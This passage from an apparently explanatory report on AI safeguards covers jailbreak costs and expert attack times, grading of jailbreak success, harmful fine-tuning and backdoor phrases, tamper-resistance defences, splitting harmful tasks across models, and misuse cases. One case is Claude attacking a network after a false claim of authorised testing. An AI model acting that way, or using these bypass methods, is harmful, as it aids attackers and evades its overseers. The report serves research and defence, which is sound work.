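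The false-alarm rate therefore matters a great deal. If it fell to 0.05%, the same classifier would block about five harmless requests for each harmful one. Anthropic's final 2026 system had roughly that rate, flagging 0.05% of all queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

Developers can also accept more false alarms. A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer sets. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026 that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

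Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four groups to show where the margin lies:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block them all.
- High-risk dual use includes developing exploits and breaking into systems to test them. Professionals do this legitimately, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to identify them.
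- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other available tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of this but blocks a large fraction as a precaution.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, should go through, though the margin catches some of them too.

Most of the downside falls on the third group, and it can grow quickly. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a wider margin raises detection from 95% to 99% and false alarms from 1% to 5%. In a million requests, it catches four more harmful ones and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each extra harmful request caught. Blocking that many could be reasonable to prevent an attack on a power grid, but it would be absurd to do so to prevent a rude poem.

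Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer. Bansal says in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that under 5% of traffic is rerouted this way.

The margin also gives the developer room for error, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only something inside the margin that was unlikely to do harm. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves the developer to decide which jailbreaks count as minor, and this was part of the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026.

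### How long expert attackers need

The longest record of independent attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often before release. By late 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long experts needed to get past the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. For the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on requests about biological misuse. For the second, the expert had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours. The often-quoted fortyfold improvement comes from this comparison. It shows that such a large improvement is possible, but it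 covers only one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended areas, so the result may not be typical.

Safeguards were much weaker elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the newest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Davies thinks this variation explains why public claims about jailbreaks conflict. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while somebody posts an offensive answer from the same model.

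The institute attributes the gains mostly to the effort that companies put into building and testing defences, such as classifiers, faster repairs and new kinds of safety training. Greater intelligence in the models doesn't seem to be the main reason. The institute found that models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

The institute's more recent tests concern cyber attacks. In April 2026 its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

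Before GPT-5.6 launched, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model). The jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

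These experts have advantages that most criminals lack. OpenAI's 2025 description of its work with the institute said that the testers had used knowledge of the system's design to create attacks, and that OpenAI had prepared special configurations for them. Someone without these advantages would probably need longer than six hours, unless somebody had already shared a working method.

Claude Fable 5 has a better record so far, though a short one. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, and Bansal reports that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found none. But the public had been able to use the model for only about three days by then, because Anthropic suspended it from 12 June to 1 July.

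### What a jailbreak costs

Hours of expert time are hard to compare between models, since experts differ and learn as they go. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to give every model the same test and express the result in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 common jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million combinations, of which the researchers drew 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

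They ran these combinations against leading models in June and July 2026. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on half of another 24. Those that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests for that area, and counted as universal if they worked on at least 54 (75%).

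| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Cost per universal jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,200, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the combinations the expert picked by hand were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored their choices to any particular model.

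The dollar figures need some care. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues divided what they had spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so they also estimated what it would cost to search until the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The estimate accounts for near-copies, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. It assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and then confirms the promising combinations on about 100. This attacker would pay between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak in this calculation. All the figures are for an attacker who already has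 FAR.AI's toolkit.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, and nobody found one at that price. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true share of working ones could still be as high as about three in 1,000, since a share that high would produce 1,000 failures in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker choosing at random would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into dollars. It applies to a random search through their collection, and somebody with a better method could pay much less.

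FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably produces dangerous help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) stresses that passing does not certify a model as secure. Failing is more informative, because other companies already use defences that stop these attacks. It also notes that an attacker can try another model if one refuses, so a company's strong safeguards do less good while a comparable model remains easy to break.

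### Why FAR.AI found nothing where the UK institute succeeded

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK institute found them for both. The results are compatible because the testers attacked in different ways.

FAR.AI used static attacks, which its software prepared in advance and did not change in response to what the model did. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic methods, which repeatedly revise an attack according to the target's answers, because running them thousands of times would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The UK institute's experts could adapt their attacks as they went and had hours to spend on a single system.

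The institute's tests also differed from FAR.AI's in scope and timing. FAR.AI tested ordinary chat, whereas the institute also tested long tasks with tools. The institute attacked GPT-5.6 before launch, and FAR.AI tested the version on sale in July, after OpenAI had blocked the attacks the institute reported.

A defence that stops every known attack may still be easy to beat for someone who studies it. Nasr and colleagues showed this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where attacks adapted to each target broke most of twelve published defences. Such attacks also take less expert time than they used to, because automated search can now do much of the trial and error.

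Static tests are still worth running because they are easy to run and repeat, and they identify the models that a person with little skill could break. An adaptive test gives a better idea of what a determined specialist could do, but there is little need to run one on a model that has already failed a static test.

Developers' reports often don't answer either question. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real traffic and from red-teaming, and also refuses fewer harmless ones. This suggests improvement, but a comparison with the previous model doesn't tell an outsider how many hours a universal jailbreak would take. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) shows that the company still relies on more than the model's own refusals. It releases the same model in two forms, and the one for general use has extra safeguards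 in biology and cybersecurity.

### Who decides that a jailbreak worked?

All these numbers depend on how a person, or more often a piece of software, decides whether an answer was harmful enough to count. Early studies often counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal, so they counted useless answers as successes. Most researchers now have a language model judge the answers, usually against a list of points that a harmful answer would contain.

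Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels. On a set of 400 answers, the best judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. On a harder set containing only answers in which the model had not refused, more than a third of the answers that one widely used judge marked as successful jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels. The two best judges break the decision into smaller questions instead of asking only for an overall verdict. One of them had an advantage because its creators had compiled one of the two test sets, but it also came first on the other set.

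The most successful participants in Anthropic's 2025 trial mainly exploited the judge that graded the model's answers. Some rephrased a dangerous question until it was nearly innocent, and others got the model to write at such length that it covered many of the points on the grading list by accident. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading had been the weakest part of their system. The trial's results may therefore overstate how much useful information people obtained.

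FAR.AI's automated judges err in the other direction. When Timm and colleagues checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of every technique's successes, even a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses must be less evenly spread than that, because the expert's combinations produced ten universal biological jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of good biological safeguards than it seems.

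"Universal" also has no fixed meaning. Sharma and colleagues looked for a method that would get answers to all ten of their questions, and Cunningham and colleagues for one that would get answers to all eight of theirs. FAR.AI requires 75%. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final 2026 system yielded six answers out of eight, which is exactly 75%, so it might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's rule, although the two groups grade individual answers differently.

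The programmer Simon Willison objected in 2025 that a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. Anthropic has in effect replied that complicated projects need every step. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This argument is fair for a beginner who depends on the model throughout. But an expert stuck on one step needs only one answer, and a beginner may be able to fill some of the gaps from a textbook or another model.

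A judge can also accept an answer that is wrong. FAR.AI checks whether answers are specific and relevant, but not whether they are accurate. Getting past safeguards has sometimes made models noticeably less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguising attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who needs reliable instructions would have gained much less than the success rate suggests. But the UK institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 apparently caused no such loss, and Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research that found the loss disappears as models become more capable.

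## Does safety training survive when someone else can retrain the model?

Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning lets someone other than the developer change the model itself, and ordinary safety training doesn't survive much of it. Fine-tuning on just ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and even fine-tuning on harmless text weakens them. The defence that has withstood the most retraining is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, but researchers have only shown this working in small models and for one kind of knowledge.

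### Why a few examples are enough

Fine-tuning looks for a change to the weights that makes the answers in the training examples more probable. If θ stands for the current weights and Δ for the change, it minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δ)

where uᵢ is the request in example i and aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. The procedure is the same whether aᵢ is a refusal or a bomb recipe.

The attacker has an easier job than the developer, because the model already has the knowledge and the attacker only needs to stop it from refusing. A small change can do this, since safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

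Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave one of the first clear demonstrations that retraining can weaken safety training. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They did the same to the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines, with five updates to the weights. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table gives the share that received the worst grade.

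| Fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The Alpaca result concerns people who mean no harm. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to help schoolchildren with homework could weaken the chatbot's refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

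### When the developer does the retraining

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer uploads examples to the company, which trains a private copy and runs it on its own computers. The customer never receives the weights. The company can therefore inspect the examples, add some of its own, test the new model, filter its answers and shut it down.

Most of these checks can fail. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful requests through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged 17. GPT-4 flagged all 100 harmful examples but none of the ten that taught obedience. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the 100 harmful ones cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model can also mislead. The researchers trained one version to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase, and it gave harmful answers to 4.2% of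 ordinary test requests and 63.3% of those with the phrase. Inspection also exposes honest customers' training data, which may be confidential.

By 2025 some services screened training data well enough to stop many of the older attacks. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training examples, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers got past the screening by hiding a small share of harmful examples among harmless ones. They also trained the models to respond to particular jailbreaks, which worked much better than training on harmful answers alone. Jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary prompts also tended to work better in training.

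The strongest version of this attack brought nearly every model close to the maximum score for specific, convincing answers to harmful requests. Fine-tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well on a general knowledge test as they had before fine-tuning, so an attacker would have lost little capability.

These results are serious, but the scores don't show that the answers were correct. The results also don't cover Anthropic's best models. Customers couldn't fine-tune those, and keeping the most capable models out of a fine-tuning service is itself a safeguard.

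In *Illusory Safety*, an earlier report on the same project, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used on closed models. They complained that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend these models. A more sophisticated attacker could try to evade the filter, but the developer could improve it.

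Companies have responded unevenly. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their attacks before publishing them in 2023, and screening became stricter afterwards. FAR.AI's third-quarter newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reports that OpenAI closed a way around GPT-5's safeguards and that several companies made their models less likely to write persuasive extremist material. It lists no comparable fix for fine-tuning. Newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still scored close to 100% for harmfulness after FAR.AI retrained them.

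*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that retraining through fine-tuning services can also remove the safeguards of closed models, so restricting open weights would leave the underlying problem in place. The paper describes this weakness fairly, but a company that discovers a maliciously retrained model on its own service can delete it, which it can't do to a copy on somebody else's computer.

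### Training a model to resist retraining

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't screen the examples other people train it on or filter its answers, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

The best-known attempt to put it there is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began by suppressing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. They then repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover that knowledge, and adjusted the starting weights so that the attack would fail. The training minimises

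λ₁ E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L₁ is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L₂ is low if the original model still handles ordinary text well. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to decide how much each goal counts.

The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, and guessing scores 25%. Without any defence, the model got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right. Earlier methods could bring this down to about 30%, but fine-tuning restored it to more than 60%. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before retraining and 35.2% afterwards, averaged over 26 attacks. However, TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from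 67.3% to 54.7%, and it was much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the biosecurity attacks from the TAR paper, which had reported that two of them failed completely. They ran each attack five times and changed only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. For all three attacks, the most successful run raised the model's score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. RepNoise, another defence, also failed when they repeated its original tests with the examples in random order.

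An attacker needs only one successful run, so averaging results over many attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying.

Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks had failed because TAR made the first steps of retraining so unstable that they damaged the model. More careful training settings avoided this. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text could also recover much of the suppressed knowledge.

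The side effects were worse than the original tests had shown. One TAR model often produced nonsense when asked simple biology questions, such as what microbiology is. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did.

Early claims for TAR said it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version of the paper claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still hinder some attackers. They compare this to rating a safe, which may be certified only to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A model's developer could make a similarly limited promise, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee against every attacker.

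### Leaving the knowledge out

Suppressed knowledge is easy to recover because most of it is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop a model from learning the knowledge at all.

O'Brien and colleagues checked each pretraining document for a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. If a document contained at least two of these terms, a small classifier decided whether to remove it. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full collection.

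They used the same kind of biosecurity questions as Tamirisa and colleagues but removed many that a model could answer without knowing any biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered text scored about the same as guessing. They had no measurable loss in general ability.

The filtered models also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers over 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

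The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates its cost at $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the larger obstacle to be finding good training data. The research dataset they used in place of truly dangerous material cost more than $200,000 to produce, together with its companion datasets and tests, and the dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But an attacker might need much less of it, and nobody has measured how much. It's also unclear how the number of steps changes with model size, so the $200 estimate can't simply be scaled up to a leading system.

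#### Knowledge from outside the model

A model doesn't have to remember a fact if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

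How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who has found the right paper can read it without a model's help. But a more capable model could search many papers and explain how their findings fit together.

Filtering training data is also a poor way to stop behaviour that requires no special knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents but can learn a willingness to insult or deceive people from almost any text. If so, filtering could help against biological weapons but would do little about fraud.

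### OpenAI's worst-case test

If a developer can't rely on safeguards in the weights, it can ask what the model would do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

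Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. The researchers then tried to make it as dangerous as possible by training it to research biology questions on the web and to solve hacking challenges. The biology training included material from experts and exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols.

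The retrained model did better on biology than before, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It also did worse than o3 overall in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

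Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3). They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available to everyone, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The actual increase may have been even smaller, because they didn't retrain the competing models in the same way.

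This is a much better basis for a release decision than a count of refusals, because someone can remove the refusals in an afternoon. But if every developer relies on a comparison with existing open models, each release can add only a little risk while the total grows a good deal. The comparison with a fixed danger level is therefore important too. Even that comparison covers only what OpenAI could get the model to do in 2025, and attackers will be able to use later training methods on the same weights.

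OpenAI's results also suggest that removing only part of the relevant training data achieves little. The company removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter tried to remove nearly everything relevant.

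According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have tested the effects of harmful retraining and reported the results before release.

### Attacks that need no retraining

Attackers often do not need to retrain a model to misuse it. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, using only prompts sent to DeepSeek's own service (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The test involved no fine-tuning, so its results do not show how well the model's safeguards resist retraining.

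The model refused every direct harmful request. Three kinds of jailbreak each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on requests involving weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and terrorism. The slowest took about 150 minutes of an attacker's time. The quickest took about 15, because someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and it still worked unchanged. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

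DeepSeek could block such prompts on its own service but not on downloaded copies. It could release a better version of the model, but it couldn't force anyone to switch.

Simple attacks also defeat some of the defences designed to withstand retraining. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer defence called SEAM, which tries to make a model lose its general abilities if anyone fine-tunes it for harm. They located a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and edited the weights to remove it, without fine-tuning the models.

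On one set of harmful requests, this attack raised the success rate against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 2% to 73% when SEAM protected the model, and from 5% to 26% when TAR did. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. But trying only the ten most promising versions still achieved about 85% of the full success rate, averaged across both defenses and three sets of requests. Kuo and colleagues added this kind of attack to the defensive training and reduced its success by 10% to 20%, which is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

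*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can more easily alter its prompts or internal activity. The outlook in late 2026 is not much better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that leading methods for removing knowledge from a trained model have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. It describes work on mathematically verifiable limits as promising, but nobody has demonstrated such limits on a leading model.

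### Is it reasonable to publish weights?

There is a strong case for publishing models, partly because it helps safety research. O'Brien and colleagues could study retraining in detail because they had full access to their models, and they published the models so that others could too. Kuo and colleagues found the weakness in SEAM by working directly on open models.

Open weights also help defenders, because a security team whose legitimate work falls within a closed model's safety margin can use an open model instead. They also give people some independence from the developer, since a downloaded model keeps working even if the developer suspends access. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026, its users had to wait or find an alternative.

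The same permanence is the main argument against publishing. Murphy and colleagues say companies should assume that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and willing to help with anything. This is a sensible assumption for open weights. Safety training still prevents some casual misuse, but a developer shouldn't count on it to stop anyone prepared to spend an evening removing it.

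Whether a release is reasonable then depends mostly on what the model can do without its safeguards and how much that adds to what people can already get. OpenAI had decent evidence that gpt-oss added little when it was released in 2025. That claim will be harder to defend for models that can carry out serious cyber attacks or guide a novice through making a weapon. If the evidence is unclear, the developer has a good reason to wait, because it can't take the weights back once it publishes them.

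## What harm have people done with deployed models, and did they have to break the safeguards?

People have used commercial AI models to steal data, demand ransoms, spy on governments, spread covert propaganda and write guidance software for rockets. They rarely needed an elaborate jailbreak. Some lied to the model about who they were, and others used stolen or disguised accounts. Many asked for ordinary help, such as editing a report, that the model would give anyone. Safety training can do little about a request when the facts that make it harmful are not in the conversation.

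### Why a model often can't tell

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in 2024 in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model is not given. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, developers would have to make it refuse to write any emails, including honest sales emails.

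Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a model that never wrote anything false could still help a propagandist, who could take its accurate news summaries and add a misleading context. They cite research on social media which found that true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did.

They conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

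Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. The essay originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still think that refusing all nude images is worthwhile, because legitimate users lose little. Those users would lose far too much if models refused to write any emails.

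Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures do belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think safety training is useless.

Monitoring can restore some of the missing context, because a company reviewing an account after an attack can treat the attack as evidence of what the user intended. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of review a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model.

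### Where the line falls in cybersecurity

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Defenders have some use for the work in every class, so whether a request is misuse can depend heavily on facts outside the prompt.

| Class | Further examples | Which defenders need this |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Evading antivirus software, removing stolen data from a network | Those who imitate attackers |
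| High-risk dual use | Gaining extra privileges on a system, escaping from a virtual machine | Professionals hired to test security |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Most of the people who ask |
| Benign | Analysing malware, reviewing logs | Almost everyone who asks |

Anthropic explains that, in the high-risk class, whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and who authorised it. A classifier can't establish either from a prompt, because a criminal can claim to have a contract as easily as a professional can.

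Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but let it find flaws that those models can. A search for the same flaw could therefore move from the high-risk class to the low-risk class if a competitor released a better model.

Developers have to choose whether to risk allowing misuse or blocking legitimate work. In spring 2026, researchers at the security company LayerX told Claude that they were testing a network's defences, and Claude attacked the network. The Star reports that Anthropic left this loophole open for weeks after LayerX described it. Closing it might have stopped some criminals, but it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. With Fable 5, Anthropic chose instead to risk blocking legitimate work.

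### Harm assembled from harmless answers

A person can also keep the harmful part of a project away from the model that would refuse it. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this by giving the difficult, harmless part of a task to a strong model with good safety training and the easy, malicious part to a weaker model that was less likely to refuse.

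Researchers tested whether Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 2 70B, separately and together, could produce working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged the results. Opus alone never succeeded, because it nearly always refused. Llama alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, mainly because it couldn't write good enough programs. Together the two models succeeded 42.7% of the time, although Opus never received a request for anything harmful.

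The gain from adding Opus depends on what the weaker model can already do. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded 24.3% of the time alone and 49.7% with Opus. Opus doubled the attacker's success, but Mistral 7B already had much of the capability alone. Jones and colleagues expect the danger to increase as both kinds of model improve. Their test problems were synthetic, and no security professional checked the programs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large difference between them.

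Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much dangerous knowledge an attacker can gain from answers a model is permitted to give. The attacker's small model broke a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, asked a larger model these questions and combined the answers. A classifier screened the larger model's inputs and outputs. The forbidden questions were multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, so the researchers could compare the small model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the attack.

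They measured the gain as

leakage = p₂ log(p₂ / p₁)

where p₁ is the probability that the small model gives to the correct answer before the attack and p₂ is the probability afterwards. Multiplying by p₂ gives more weight to attacks that leave the attacker nearly certain. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

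Glukhov and colleagues compared this method with an automated jailbreak that tried to get the larger model to answer the forbidden question directly.

| Attacker's model | Subject | Leakage from harmless questions | Leakage from jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

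The harmless questions revealed more in every comparison, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. They also set off the classifier less often than the jailbreak did. With Llama as the attacker's model, the classifier flagged an average of 0.03 exchanges per attack in biology, compared with 0.13 for the jailbreak. An attack typically took six exchanges, so a company that waited for repeated flags would have missed most of these attackers.

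Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than making a weapon, and the jailbreak was only one of many that an attacker might try. But Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on these details: any defence that guarantees a limit on this kind of leakage must also make the model less useful to honest people. Their own design returns empty answers at random, more often when an answer could reveal more, so a biology student would receive some of them too.

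Attackers already combine tools, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different points in an operation. No single company then sees the whole operation, however carefully it monitors its own accounts.

### Theft, extortion and espionage

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. According to The Japan Times (2025), the victims included hospitals and other health care bodies, emergency services, government agencies and religious institutions. The hacker demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

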